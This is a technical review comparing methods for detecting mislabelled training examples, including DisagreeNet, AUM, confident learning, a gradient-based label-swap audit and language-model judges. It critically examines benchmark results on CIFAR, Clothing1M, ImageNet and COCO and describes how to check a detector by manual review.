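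A direct test would be to run DisagreeNet twice on the same networks, once with its own cut-off and once with the true noise rate, and compare the F1 scores. Shwartz and colleagues ran DisagreeNet with the true noise rate on a nine-layer network, but published only the accuracy after retraining.

### Auditing only the final model

Most of the detectors above need records of the training run or extra training. The loss at the last epoch needs neither, but it loses much of its signal once the network has memorised the wrong labels. The label-swap audit, which Li and colleagues published in November 2026, also needs only the finished network and its training set, and it keeps more of the signal. It looks at the gradient, which lists how much and in which direction each of the network's parameters would change if training continued on one example. The audit works like this:

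1. For each example, compute the gradient for the given label, using certain parameters in the last four blocks of the network.
2. Ignore the signs and divide by the total, so that the values add up to 1. Li and colleagues call the result the gradient allocation. It shows where in the network the example asks for changes, but not how large they are.
3. Average the allocations of all the examples with the same given label, to get a typical pattern for each class.
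4. Find the other class whose pattern the example's allocation resembles most.
5. Give the example that class as its label and compute the allocation again.
6. For each of the two labels, measure how much better the allocation fits the label's own class than the best of the other classes. Flag the example if the new label does better.

The second step lets the audit work after memorisation. When a network becomes confident in a wrong label, the gradient shrinks towards zero. If three of the gradient's values shrink from 0.3, −0.1 and 0.6 to 0.003, −0.001 and 0.006, the allocation is 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 both times.

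Li and colleagues prove that the network's confidence enters the gradient as a single factor, which the division cancels. They don't prove that the rest of the pattern stays the same during training, and in the last layer it apparently changes. When they ran the audit on that layer alone, its average ROC AUC fell from 0.957 after two epochs to 0.654 at the end of training. With the four blocks, it was 0.958 at the end, which is experimental evidence that the pattern survives deeper in the network.

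The tests with asymmetric noise used a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, trained for 40 epochs, with each run repeated five times. On CIFAR-10, the noise changed 40% of the labels in some classes to a similar class, making 20.1% of all labels wrong. On CIFAR-100, it affected every class and made 39.9% of all labels wrong.

| Method | What it needs | ROC AUC, CIFAR-10 | ROC AUC, CIFAR-100 |
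|---|---|---|---|
| Label-swap audit | final network | 0.992 | 0.935 |
| Feature margin | final network | 0.956 | 0.796 |
| TracIn | five saved versions of the network | 0.909 | 0.709 |
| Confident learning | four more training runs | 0.919 | 0.691 |

The feature margin compares an example's representation in the last layer with the average of each class. TracIn adds up how much training on an example would reduce the loss on that example. The audit had the highest ROC AUC in each of the ten runs. Its precision was also higher than confident learning's, at 96% against 77% on CIFAR-10 and 95% against 56% on CIFAR-100.

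Under symmetric noise, the difference from confident learning is smaller. These F1 scores follow from the average precision and the average share of examples flagged:

| Symmetric noise | Label-swap audit | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | 0.96 | 0.89 |

Li and colleagues' scores look better than DisagreeNet's, but they used networks pretrained on ImageNet to recognise objects, while DisagreeNet's networks were trained only on the noisy training set. They didn't test DisagreeNet or AUM on their pretrained networks, so we don't know how much of the gap is due to the audit.

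Someone who still controls the training run may not need the audit. After two epochs, the plain loss of the same pretrained network had a ROC AUC of 0.999 on CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise and 0.992 with 60%. The audit of the finished network scored 0.995 at both noise levels. It is mainly useful for a network that someone else has trained. Checking 5,000 images took 14 seconds, while the extra training that confident learning needs took about 23 minutes.

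Even the audit misses many errors between similar classes. Li and colleagues also trained the network on 50,000 photographs of 1,000 species, again with 40% of the labels wrong. The audit found 97% of the errors when the wrong label was a random species, but only 49% when it was a related one. Its precision with related species was 84%, which gives an F1 of 0.62. This is the same as DisagreeNet's F1 on CIFAR-100 with 40% asymmetric noise, and not far above the 0.57 for flagging everything. But the audit is much better than flagging everything for anyone planning to delete the flagged photographs, since about five in six of the deleted labels would be wrong instead of two in five.

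## Accuracy after retraining as evidence of detection

Researchers can also test a detector indirectly by deleting the examples it flags, training a new network on the rest, and measuring that network's accuracy on a test set with trusted labels. If the flags were right, the new network should be more accurate than one trained on all the examples. This test doesn't require a list of the wrong labels, and it measures accuracy, which is what many users ultimately want.

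Accuracy after retraining is the only test in which Shwartz and colleagues compare DisagreeNet with INCV and MentorNet. MentorNet reduces the influence of suspect examples rather than deleting them, and INCV brings some of them back into training later. The accuracy of both methods therefore depends on how they train as well as on which labels they flag.

### The published accuracies

The table gives test accuracy in percent. Random deletion removes a random share of the training set equal to the noise rate, so the proportion of wrong labels stays about the same. The oracle trains only on the clean examples.

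| | Random deletion | MentorNet | INCV | AUM | DisagreeNet | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 87.2 | 86.7 | 89.5 | 90.2 | 93.1 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% symmetric | 81.6 | 81.9 | 86.8 | 87.5 | 91.1 | 94.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% symmetric | 64.4 | – | 81.1 | 82.1 | 83.9 | 92.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% symmetric | 65.5 | 64.2 | 58.6 | 65.5 | 77.3 | 78.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% symmetric | 49.1 | 57.5 | 55.4 | 61.3 | 71.8 | 75.4 |
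| CIFAR-100, 60% symmetric | 28.7 | – | 43.7 | 53.0 | 64.7 | 70.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% asymmetric | 89.5 | – | 88.3 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | 79.3 | – | 79.8 | 58.7 | 91.9 | 94.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% asymmetric | 65.2 | – | 56.8 | 59.7 | 73.9 | 78.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% asymmetric | 44.6 | – | 44.4 | 40.2 | 61.3 | 75.0 |

DisagreeNet leads in every row, by between 1.8 and 16.9 points over the best of the other three methods.

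MentorNet has no result at 60% noise because its published code worked only with prepared copies of the CIFAR datasets at noise rates of 20%, 40% and 80%. Shwartz and colleagues took the figures for all three rival methods from Pleiss and colleagues, who had run MentorNet with that code. At 80% noise, MentorNet reached an accuracy of 34.0% on CIFAR-10 and 24.3% on CIFAR-100, against 54.4% and 31.7% for AUM, but the DisagreeNet comparison stops at 60%.

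Pleiss and colleagues didn't report results for MentorNet under asymmetric noise, but Chen and colleagues reported some from their own tests of INCV. On CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise, MentorNet reached 77.3% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for Co-teaching and 86.0% for INCV.

### Different networks and different stopping points

The figures for the competing methods come from another paper, which used a different network. Pleiss and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 for every method, while Shwartz and colleagues retrained a DenseNet. The training settings also differed. For example, the ResNet-32 was normally trained on batches of 256 images and the DenseNet on batches of 32.

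The two oracles show how much this matters, since neither uses a detector. On CIFAR-100 with 20% symmetric noise, the DenseNet oracle reached 78.2% and the ResNet-32 oracle 64.5%, a difference of 13.7 points. DisagreeNet's lead over AUM in that row is only 11.8 points. The oracles differ by more than the two methods do in all six rows with symmetric noise, so those rows are not evidence that DisagreeNet was better at finding the wrong labels.

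Random deletion shows the same problem clearly. In that row it scores 65.5%, the same as AUM and higher than MentorNet or INCV. With 20% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-100, it beats AUM by 5.5 points and INCV by 8.4. These results don't show that deleting examples at random is a good way to clean a dataset, because the random deletion scores come from the DenseNet and the others from the ResNet-32.

The choice of epoch also favours DisagreeNet. Shwartz and colleagues report accuracy at the best epoch of retraining, whereas Pleiss and colleagues report the last epoch because they assume that the user has no clean validation set. This matters most when many wrong labels remain, since a network is often most accurate before it has memorised them. With 40% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, the ResNet-32 trained on the whole noisy dataset finished at 56.7%. The DenseNet reached 81.6% at its best epoch after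 random deletion, even though it had fewer examples and the same noise rate. It isn't possible to tell from the published figures how much of that 25-point difference comes from the network, the other settings or the choice of epoch.

Changing only the network can also reverse a ranking. On CIFAR-10 with 60% symmetric noise, DisagreeNet reached 87.6% with a ResNet-18 and 83.9% with the DenseNet. This 3.7-point difference is twice DisagreeNet's lead over AUM in the main table.

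### Comparing each method with its own oracle

Subtracting each method's accuracy from that of the oracle in the same paper gives a fairer comparison. The oracle is the DenseNet for DisagreeNet and the ResNet-32 for the other methods. The table gives the shortfall in percentage points, and a minus sign means the method beat its oracle.

| | MentorNet | INCV | AUM | DisagreeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
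| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 4.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% symmetric | 8.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% symmetric | – | 8.1 | 7.1 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% symmetric | 0.3 | 5.9 | −1.0 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% symmetric | 3.5 | 5.6 | −0.3 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% symmetric | – | 11.5 | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% asymmetric | – | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | – | 9.4 | 30.5 | 2.4 |
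| CIFAR-100, 20% asymmetric | – | 7.9 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% asymmetric | – | 16.8 | 21.0 | 13.7 |

Under symmetric noise, AUM is now closest to its oracle in all six rows, and even MentorNet does about as well as DisagreeNet on CIFAR-100. Some of these differences are too small to mean much. For instance, at 60% noise on CIFAR-10, the ResNet-32 oracle had a standard deviation of 0.9 points between runs.

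DisagreeNet still leads under asymmetric noise. Its lead is narrow at a noise rate of 20% but large at 40%, especially over AUM on CIFAR-10. In that case, deleting the examples AUM flagged raised the ResNet-32's accuracy only from 56.3% to 58.7%, which fits AUM's low recall under heavy asymmetric noise.

INCV's result in the same row is less certain. Pleiss and colleagues measured 79.8% with the public code, but Chen and colleagues, who developed INCV, had reported 86.0% with the same type of network and noise rate. The two papers agree to within 0.2 points at 20% symmetric noise, so something specific to the asymmetric test must differ. The higher figure would put INCV about 3.2 points below the ResNet-32 oracle, close to DisagreeNet's gap of 2.4 points. This comparison is rough because the oracle and the 86.0% come from different training set-ups.

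Subtracting the oracle's accuracy doesn't remove every difference either, because a shortfall of three points means more for a network that is wrong on 5% of the test images than for one that is wrong on 10%. On CIFAR-100 with 40% asymmetric noise, DisagreeNet made 55% more errors than its oracle, AUM 54% more and INCV 43% more, so DisagreeNet no longer has an advantage when the increase in errors is measured relative to the oracle. It keeps its advantage on CIFAR-10, where the figures in the main table give 42% more errors for DisagreeNet, 87% for INCV and 282% for AUM.

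The best evidence for DisagreeNet in the main table comes from the DenseNet runs alone. With 40% asymmetric noise, deleting the examples it flagged instead of random ones raised accuracy from 79.3% to 91.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 44.6% to 61.3% on CIFAR-100. The flags were clearly useful, even on CIFAR-100, where their F1 was only 0.62. If DisagreeNet flagged exactly 40% of the CIFAR-100 training examples, deleting them cut the noise rate from 40% to about 25%.

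### Inconsistent figures in the appendix

Shwartz and colleagues used their nine-layer network, with the true noise rate given, to compare DisagreeNet with methods that need to know that rate. This could have helped to show whether DisagreeNet's weak point under asymmetric noise is its cut-off, but some of the results can't be right as printed:

| DisagreeNet on CIFAR-100, nine-layer network | Symmetric noise | Asymmetric noise |
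|---|---|---|
| 10% noise | 69.86% | 69.83% |
| 20% noise | 67.99% | 67.99% |
| 40% noise | 62.89% | 62.89% |

Two separate experiments are very unlikely to agree to the second decimal place at two noise rates. The agreement is also implausible because, at 40% noise, the DenseNet did 10.5 points worse under asymmetric noise than under symmetric noise. Someone probably copied two entries into the wrong rows, and we can't tell from the table which type of noise they belong to. Shwartz and colleagues repeat the same numbers in the later thesis. So the apparent lead over LEC on CIFAR-100 with asymmetric noise, 9 points at 20% and 15 at 40%, is unreliable.

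The CIFAR-10 entries have no such duplicates. With 40% asymmetric noise, DisagreeNet reached 86.9% and LEC 86.5%, so DisagreeNet's advantage nearly disappeared when both methods were given the noise rate. With 60% symmetric noise, DisagreeNet reached 81.8% and LEC 80.5%.

The results for Tiny ImageNet with symmetric noise also conflict. The main table gives DisagreeNet an accuracy of 64.5% at 20% noise and 58.5% at 40%, but another table gives 62.5% and 55.7% for what appears to be the same test. DisagreeNet falls 0.9 and 2.3 points short of the oracle with the first pair of figures, and 2.9 and 5.1 points short with the second.

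The appendix also shows how much the set-up can matter. O2U, one of the other methods, repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate and looks for examples whose loss stays high. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, its accuracy is 79.6% in the table for the nine-layer network and 90.3% in another table for an unspecified network. DisagreeNet's accuracy in the main table is 91.1%, so its lead over O2U could be 11.5 points or 0.8 points.

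### Equal accuracy from different flags

Even with the same network and the same stopping point, accuracy after retraining measures detection only loosely. Li and colleagues ran a well-controlled version of this test, which gives good evidence that their label-swap audit finds harmful labels. They retrained with the original settings and random seed after deleting the flagged examples, and again after deleting an equal number of random examples. Deleting the flagged examples raised accuracy in all 22 noisy settings, by an average of 11.5 points, while random deletion changed it by between −1.7 and +1.8 points.

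It is much weaker evidence about which detector finds them best. In 11 of these settings, Li and colleagues also deleted the examples with the highest loss, matching the number of deletions, and the examples that confident learning flagged, however many there were:

| Deleted examples | Share that was mislabelled | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Label-swap audit | 93.7% | 90.2% |
| Confident learning | 84.6% | 90.3% |
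| Highest loss | 75.3% | 85.8% |

Retraining after the audit and after confident learning gives similar accuracy, although the share of correct labels among confident learning's deletions is more than twice as large. Confident learning deleted up to 2.8 times as many examples as the audit, so it probably offset its extra false alarms by finding more of the errors. Either method would suit someone who wants a trained network, but the difference in precision matters a lot to someone who plans to pay people to recheck the flagged examples.

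Deleting correctly labelled examples can improve accuracy. Pleiss and colleagues ran AUM on CIFAR-100 without adding any noise. It removed 13% of the training images, and the test error fell from 33.0% to 31.8%. An earlier audit estimated that 5.85% of the test labels are wrong. If the training labels are wrong about as often, more than half of the deleted images were correctly labelled. Some were presumably so ambiguous that the network learned little from them. Deleting random images always increased the error, so the choice of images mattered, but an image can harm this network's accuracy without being mislabelled.

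This also helps to explain how AUM could beat its oracle. The oracle excludes only the labels that the experimenters corrupted and keeps any errors and ambiguous images already in CIFAR-100, so it is a useful reference point but not an upper limit. Batch size may also have affected the final accuracy. After a deletion, Pleiss and colleagues used smaller batches to keep the number of training steps the same, and they had chosen small batches for the detection run because these reduce memorisation.

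Other deletions do damage that F1 doesn't measure. Suppose two detectors find the same number of errors in CIFAR-10 with 20% noise, and each wrongly deletes 1,000 correctly labelled photographs. One deletes 100 from each class, while the other deletes 1,000 cats, a quarter of all the correctly labelled ones. Their F1 scores are identical, but a network retrained on the second detector's remaining data will probably be worse at recognising cats. Confident learning's class weights may repair some of this damage without making the flags more accurate.

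A fall in accuracy is also ambiguous. In *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026), deleting flagged apps and retraining never improved the predictions, and they got worse as more apps were deleted. In a smaller training set, reversing the labels that all three detectors flagged left the ROC AUC almost unchanged, at 0.7935 compared with 0.7941 without the reversals. The detectors may mostly have flagged apps that were hard to predict. But the test set kept its original labels, and if these contain the same kinds of errors, a model that has stopped making those errors will not score higher.

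### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

To use retraining as a test of detection, the experimenters would need to keep the following the same for every detector:

- the training images and the corrupted labels, including which classes they confuse under asymmetric noise;
- the final network, its starting weights, the learning rate, the batch size and the number of training steps;
- the stopping rule, which should be either the last epoch or an epoch chosen without trusted labels;
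- the treatment of the flagged examples, such as deletion followed by ordinary training, with the same rule for weighting the classes;
- the information available to the detector, above all whether it knows the noise rate.

Each detector should run once with its own cut-off and once flagging a fixed number of examples. The same final network should also be trained on the full noisy dataset, on the clean examples alone, and on what remains after deleting as many random examples as the detector flagged. Reporting precision and recall alongside accuracy would show whether a gain came from finding more errors.

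DisagreeNet uses much more computation than AUM to detect mislabelled examples, so the computation for detection needs a separate comparison. Retraining needs only each detector's list of flagged examples, so DisagreeNet and AUM could use the same final network without changing either method. INCV and MentorNet would first need a rule for producing such a list.

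## Detection on labels that people and rules got wrong

Experimenters who corrupt labels themselves know which ones are wrong, and they usually pick the examples at random. People and search engines instead mix up related classes, and their errors are most common on blurred, crowded or ambiguous images, which are also hard for classifiers. Someone has to relabel the examples to score a detector on these errors, so the score is only as reliable as the new labels.

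### Four datasets and their noise rates

| Dataset | Source of the given labels | Source of the truth | Noise rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority label | three crowdworkers per photograph | original CIFAR-10 labels | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst label | the same crowdworkers | original CIFAR-10 labels | 40.2% |
| Clothing1M | shopping websites | people, for a subset | about 38% |
| Food-101N | web searches | people, right or wrong only | 18.5% |
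| Animal-10N | people labelling web images | figure from earlier papers | about 8% |

The two versions of CIFAR-10N contain the same photographs. The first uses the label that most of the three workers chose, while the second uses a wrong label whenever at least one worker gave one. The second version has far more errors than a normal labelling process would leave, but people made all of them. The original labels are a good but imperfect reference. According to *Hard or Mislabeled?*, the most common human vote differs from the original label for 0.8% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs.

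Clothing1M has more than a million photographs of garments in 14 classes. Its error rate varies greatly between classes, and in one class of the checked subset, Pickler and colleagues counted 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones. For Food-101N, a collection of food photographs in 101 classes, people recorded whether each label was right but not what it should have been, so these records don't show which dishes get confused. The classes in Animal-10N are five pairs of similar-looking animals, such as wolves and coyotes.

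### Estimated noise rates

DisagreeNet's estimate of the noise rate almost matches the presumed rate on Animal-10N, but on Clothing1M it is 17%, less than half the presumed 38%. AUM flagged even fewer of the Clothing1M photographs, 10.7%, so its recall would be at most 28%. The 38% comes from the checked subset and may not hold for the whole collection, but it would have to be much too high for either estimate to be accurate.

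AUM's estimate also changed with dataset size. When Pleiss and colleagues ran it on 100,000 of the photographs, it flagged 16.7% of them. They suggest that errors may be harder to find in a larger dataset because the network needs more training to memorise it.

Errors that follow a pattern could explain why both estimates are too low. In the class with 1,185 wrong labels, most of the labels are wrong, and Pickler and colleagues found that most detectors did no better than chance there. Shwartz and colleagues also saw hardly any overfitting on Clothing1M. If networks learn many of the wrong labels early, DisagreeNet has little basis for telling them from correct ones.

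Deleting the flagged photographs still helped a little. Shwartz and colleagues report an accuracy of 70.8% after DisagreeNet and 70.4% after AUM, compared with 69% for ordinary training. But the AUM figure comes from Pleiss and colleagues, whose network reached only 66.5% without deletions, so AUM raised accuracy by 3.9 points and DisagreeNet by 1.8. On Animal-10N, DisagreeNet raised accuracy from 84.1% to 85.1%.

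### Errors missed at a fixed budget

Pickler and colleagues tested single networks on three of these datasets, again letting each score flag as many examples as there were errors. The table gives the percentage of errors missed:

| Score | CIFAR-10N, majority | CIFAR-10N, worst | Clothing1M | Food-101N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, last epoch | 33.9 | 15.8 | 32.3 | 43.8 |
| Average loss | 26.3 | 17.2 | 32.1 | 36.2 |
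| Average margin (AUM) | 23.9 | 13.1 | 29.1 | 37.7 |
| Average correctness | 23.8 | 12.8 | 29.6 | 33.4 |
| Margin of average probabilities | 23.4 | 12.6 | 28.4 | 35.1 |
| Loss of average probabilities | 25.2 | 15.4 | 31.6 | 33.1 |
| Random flags | 91.0 | 59.8 | 61.7 | 81.5 |

The margin of average probabilities, which did well on artificial errors, is best in three of the four columns, but on Food-101N the loss of average probabilities does slightly better. The reason is unknown because the dataset lacks the true classes that might explain it.

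Human errors were harder to find than either kind of artificial error. On the same photographs, with the same type of network, this score missed 12.6% of the human errors at a noise rate of 40.2%, compared with 6.1% of the errors under 20% asymmetric noise and 5.7% under 50% symmetric noise. This is probably because people mislabel the photographs that the network also struggles with. The pattern of human confusions between classes is unlikely to explain the difference, because it lies somewhere between the symmetric and asymmetric patterns.

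Errors in the majority labels are even harder to detect. A majority label is usually wrong only if two of three people mislabelled the same photograph, so the remaining errors are concentrated on the most confusing photographs. The low noise rate also makes the test harder, and the figures don't separate the two effects.

The best scores, converted to F1, are 0.77 and 0.87 on the two versions of CIFAR-10N, 0.72 on Clothing1M and 0.67 on Food-101N. Flagging every example as mislabelled would give 0.17, 0.57, 0.55 and 0.31, respectively.

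Held-out predictions helped mainly when a method used only one epoch. On the majority labels, they reduced the miss rate of the last epoch's margin from 33.4% to 29.9%. They also improved the version of confident learning that flags the examples it directly counts as errors. That version improved on all four sets of labels, and most on the majority labels, where its miss rate fell from 80.4% to 52.5%. But averaging the margin over a single ordinary training run missed 23.9%, and cross-validation made that average slightly worse in all four tests.

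### Hard examples among the flags

A detector that rejects whatever a network can't predict will also reject hard examples with correct labels. Pleiss and colleagues tested this by running INCV and AUM on datasets to which they had added no errors. They deleted the flagged examples and trained again:

| Dataset | Test error, no deletion | INCV: deleted | INCV: test error | AUM: deleted | AUM: test error |
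|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1% | 8.5% | 9.1% | 3.0% | 7.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 33.0% | 27.4% | 38.2% | 13.0% | 31.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 49.3% | 27.6% | 56.1% | 19.9% | 48.6% |
| ImageNet | 24.2% | 7.4% | 29.5% | 2.7% | 24.4% |
| WebVision50 | 21.4% | 26.2% | 22.1% | 17.8% | 19.8% |
| Clothing100K | 35.8% | 25.2% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 33.5% |

INCV deleted more than a quarter of CIFAR-100. If the training labels are wrong as often as the test labels are estimated to be, at most about a fifth of the deleted examples were mislabelled. A network trained on part of CIFAR-100 misclassifies many of the remaining photographs, and INCV can't distinguish these mistakes from wrong labels.

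The last two datasets contain photographs with labels from the web. INCV deleted too much of WebVision50 but did about as well as AUM on Clothing100K, the smaller version of Clothing1M. Losing clean examples apparently mattered less on Clothing100K because it had so many wrong labels to remove.

*Hard or Mislabeled?*, published in November 2026, measures the overlap between hard and mislabelled examples more directly. Some benchmark builders keep only the images that existing models get wrong, assuming that these are difficult. The study applies such filters to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which people have relabelled twice. By the newer relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Of the images that one standard network misclassifies, 28% are mislabelled, and of the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in the main test get wrong, 61% are mislabelled.

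Requiring all 66 classifiers to reject a label is a consensus filter, and its recall is 21%, or about 1,120 of some 5,440 errors. The single network rejects a quarter of all the labels and finds 63% of the errors. The consensus filter misses most errors because at least one classifier predicts the same wrong label, as one would expect from Brodley and Friedl's formulas. The filter also had little advantage over simply averaging the classifiers' probabilities for each image's label. Among the images with the lowest averages, taking as many as the filter rejected, 58% were mislabelled.

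Of the images that all 66 classifiers misclassified, only 11% were hard in the intended sense, meaning that they showed a single, correctly labelled object. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so a classifier might reasonably have named a different one.

The two relabellings also disagree. They give the same verdict on 86% of the labels, but the older one rejects 15.7% of all labels and the newer one 11.1%, so they agree on rejecting only about 6.4%. If the older relabelling were scored as a detector against the newer one, its F1 would be about 0.48. People produced both sets of verdicts, so a low F1 on real errors can reflect uncertainty about which labels are wrong as much as a poor detector.

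### Labels made by rules, and calibration

Some datasets get their labels from simple rules, such as counting a film review as positive if it contains the word "pleasant". The rule makes the same mistake on every review that says "not pleasant", so a classifier can easily learn the mistake.

*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) uses 19 text and tabular datasets with labels from such rules and noise rates between 3% and 50%. The paper is mainly about rare classes, to which a classifier often gives too little probability, making their correct labels look suspicious.

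Calibration adjusts a classifier's probabilities to match observed frequencies. Suppose a classifier gives a group of similar messages a 30% probability of being spam, but 60% of them are spam. Within this group, a detector that uses these probabilities ranks "spam" labels (0.3) as more likely to be wrong than "legitimate" labels (0.7). Calibration raises the spam probability to 60%, which reverses the ranking because "spam" labels now get 0.6 and "legitimate" labels get 0.4.

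Chibane and colleagues learned the calibration from a separate set of examples. One version fits a rising step curve from predicted probability to observed frequency, and the other fits an S-shaped curve. In a collection of text messages with about 10% spam, the five most suspicious examples before calibration were all labelled "spam", and three of those labels were correct. After calibration, the top five included two spam messages that the rules had labelled legitimate.

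Chibane and colleagues tested AUM, the small-loss rule, a confident-learning score and a vote among classifiers trained on different samples, each with and without calibration. Across the datasets, the detectors flagged rare classes disproportionately only when uncalibrated. For each detector, the researchers deleted the most suspicious examples, trained a final classifier and measured its loss on clean test data. Calibration reduced that loss significantly for all four detectors. A few dozen calibration examples were enough to help, and the benefit levelled off in the hundreds.

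The improvement depended largely on calibrating with correct labels. When the calibration set had the same kind of errors as the training set, about as many results got worse as got better. Chibane and colleagues conclude that calibration is robust to noisy labels, which seems generous, because on average it did little harm but also little good. They also used clean validation labels to decide how many examples to delete, and they didn't report F1. The study is good evidence that calibration leads to better training sets, but it doesn't show how many more errors the detectors found.

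### Missing objects in detection datasets

In object detection, a label consists of a box around each object and a class for each box, so an annotator can miss an object or draw its box badly as well as choose the wrong class. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people re-annotate four widely used datasets. Some annotators first marked every object they could see, others then drew the boxes, and at least eleven people judged each object's class. Comparing the old and new annotations gave a list of real errors.

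In COCO, a collection of images of everyday scenes, Penquitt and colleagues found 16,219 missing boxes and 7,736 badly placed ones, but only 254 wrong classes. A detector that only compares classes would therefore miss nearly all of these errors.

They then tested three specialised detectors of annotation errors and a simple baseline. The baseline takes every object that a pretrained model called Grounding DINO finds but the original annotations lack, and ranks these objects by the model's confidence. Its F1 was the highest on all four datasets:

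| Dataset | Confidence baseline | Best specialised detector |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI (street scenes) | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Pascal VOC (everyday scenes) | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 0.34 | 0.30 |

These scores use the cut-off that maximises F1 on the known errors, which a user couldn't find without already knowing those errors. But the new annotations still miss some objects (6.1% on COCO), and when a detector correctly flags one of these, the test counts it as a false alarm. Even so, the results are much weaker than earlier tests with artificial errors had suggested.

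### Detectors that start from a pretrained model

Grounding DINO did well here because it had already learned to recognise objects from other data. Several recent methods for checking class labels also use models already trained on other data.

The simplest methods compare an example's label with those of its nearest neighbours, using features from a pretrained network. Others use CLIP, a model that turns images and text into lists of numbers that can be compared directly. If a photograph labelled "dog" is closer to the text "a photo of a bird" than to "a photo of a dog", the label is suspect. *Sanitizing Manufacturing Dataset Labels Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies CLIP to the labels of a large manufacturing dataset.

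A vision-language model can also judge a label directly. *Hard or Mislabeled?* counted an image as mislabelled if both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol rejected its label. On a random sample of ImageNet, this rule had a precision of 68% and a recall of 47%. On images that many classifiers had got wrong, where about half the labels were wrong, precision was 86% and recall was 68%. But on a sample from ImageNet-A, a set of deliberately difficult photographs, a human annotator found 14 wrong labels and the two models together caught only one.

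Language models can do the same for text, although they have the shared errors described earlier for voting. Subjective labels, such as the emotion in a message, are a further problem because a model may reject an unusual but reasonable answer. Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Hallucinate Too*, include the text and its given label among the examples shown to the model, then ask it to label that text. The model could copy the given label. If it gives a different one, they treat the given label as a probable error and replace it.

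Most users would be safer letting people make the final decision on each flagged label. In *LAMUS* (2026), a GPT model flagged suspect labels in a collection of sentences from US court decisions, and people checked them in context. This reportedly reduced the number of mislabelled sentences by nearly a fifth, which would leave most of the errors in place.

*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) also uses a language model to direct human checks, in two datasets of English sentences translated into logical formulas. About 42% of the reviewed examples contained errors, so even a perfect detector could avoid only 58% of the checks. Language models scored 11 to 23 percentage points higher against the corrected answers.

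Pretrained models can save a lot of computation, but they require something that an ensemble doesn't:

| Detector | What it needs besides the dataset | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Ten networks trained from scratch | nothing | ten full training runs |
| Pretrained network, trained briefly on the dataset | suitable pretrained network | a few epochs |
| Nearest neighbours or CLIP | suitable features, and class names for CLIP | one pass over the data |
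| Language or vision-language model as judge | clear class definitions | at least one query per example |

Training ten networks for 200 epochs each takes 2,000 passes through the dataset, while CLIP processes each image once. A very large model could still need more computation in total than a small ensemble, because each query takes far more than running a small network on one image. Brief training is a good compromise when a suitable network exists, because it takes only a few epochs.

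An ensemble remains useful for specialised data, such as sensor readings, that no pretrained model handles well. It also can't have seen the dataset's labels before, as a model trained on much of the internet may have. But it learns from the errors it is supposed to find, which can make it very poor at detecting them, as it was on Clothing1M.

### Checking a detector by hand

The tests above can't tell a user how well a detector works on a new dataset. People can find out by reviewing two random samples, one of flagged examples and one of unflagged ones. Suppose that a detector flags 5,000 of 50,000 examples:

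| | Examples | Reviewed | Found wrong | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,000 | 200 | 130 (65%) | 3,250 |
| Not flagged | 45,000 | 400 | 12 (3%) | 1,350 |

The estimated precision is 65%. There are about 3,250 + 1,350 = 4,600 errors, so the estimated noise rate is 9.2% and the recall is 3,250/4,600, or 71%. F1 is 2 × 3,250/(5,000 + 4,600) = 0.68. The flagged and unflagged groups have to be scaled up separately because flagged examples are heavily overrepresented in the sample. Pooling the reviewed examples would give a recall of 130/142, or 92%.

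Recall is less certain than precision. With Wilson intervals, which Penquitt and colleagues use for their own quality checks, the 95% interval for precision here is 58% to 71%. The interval for the share of errors among the unflagged examples is 1.7% to 5.2%, or roughly 780 to 2,330 missed errors. Even if the precision were exactly 65%, the recall could be anywhere from 58% to 81%. Further reviews should therefore go mostly to the unflagged group. Sampling more heavily from the examples just short of the cut-off, where most of the misses probably are, also helps, as long as the error rate found in each part of the group is multiplied by that part's size.

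Reviewers' mistakes also matter most among the unflagged labels. If reviewers wrongly reject 1% of correct labels, about four of the twelve errors they found there are actually correct labels. Accounting for this lowers the estimated number of missed errors to 900 and raises the estimated recall to 78%. A second reviewer should therefore check every unflagged label that the first one rejects.

The reviewers shouldn't know which examples the detector flagged, and should preferably choose a class before seeing the given label. Penquitt and colleagues found that annotators tend to confirm a suggested class. For kitchen objects in COCO, showing the suggestion raised that class's share of the answers by 17 percentage points, although on KITTI it made almost no difference. Mixing in a few examples with known answers can show how often reviewers miss a wrong label. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, the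 annotator missed 4 of 14.

Reviewers also need to be able to answer "unclear", and the report should include those answers. The annotator in that study reviewed 200 images from ImageNet-A and could not decide on 60. Of the other 140, 10% had a wrong label. The share of wrong labels in the whole sample is therefore between 7%, if all the unclear images are labelled correctly, and 37%, if none are.
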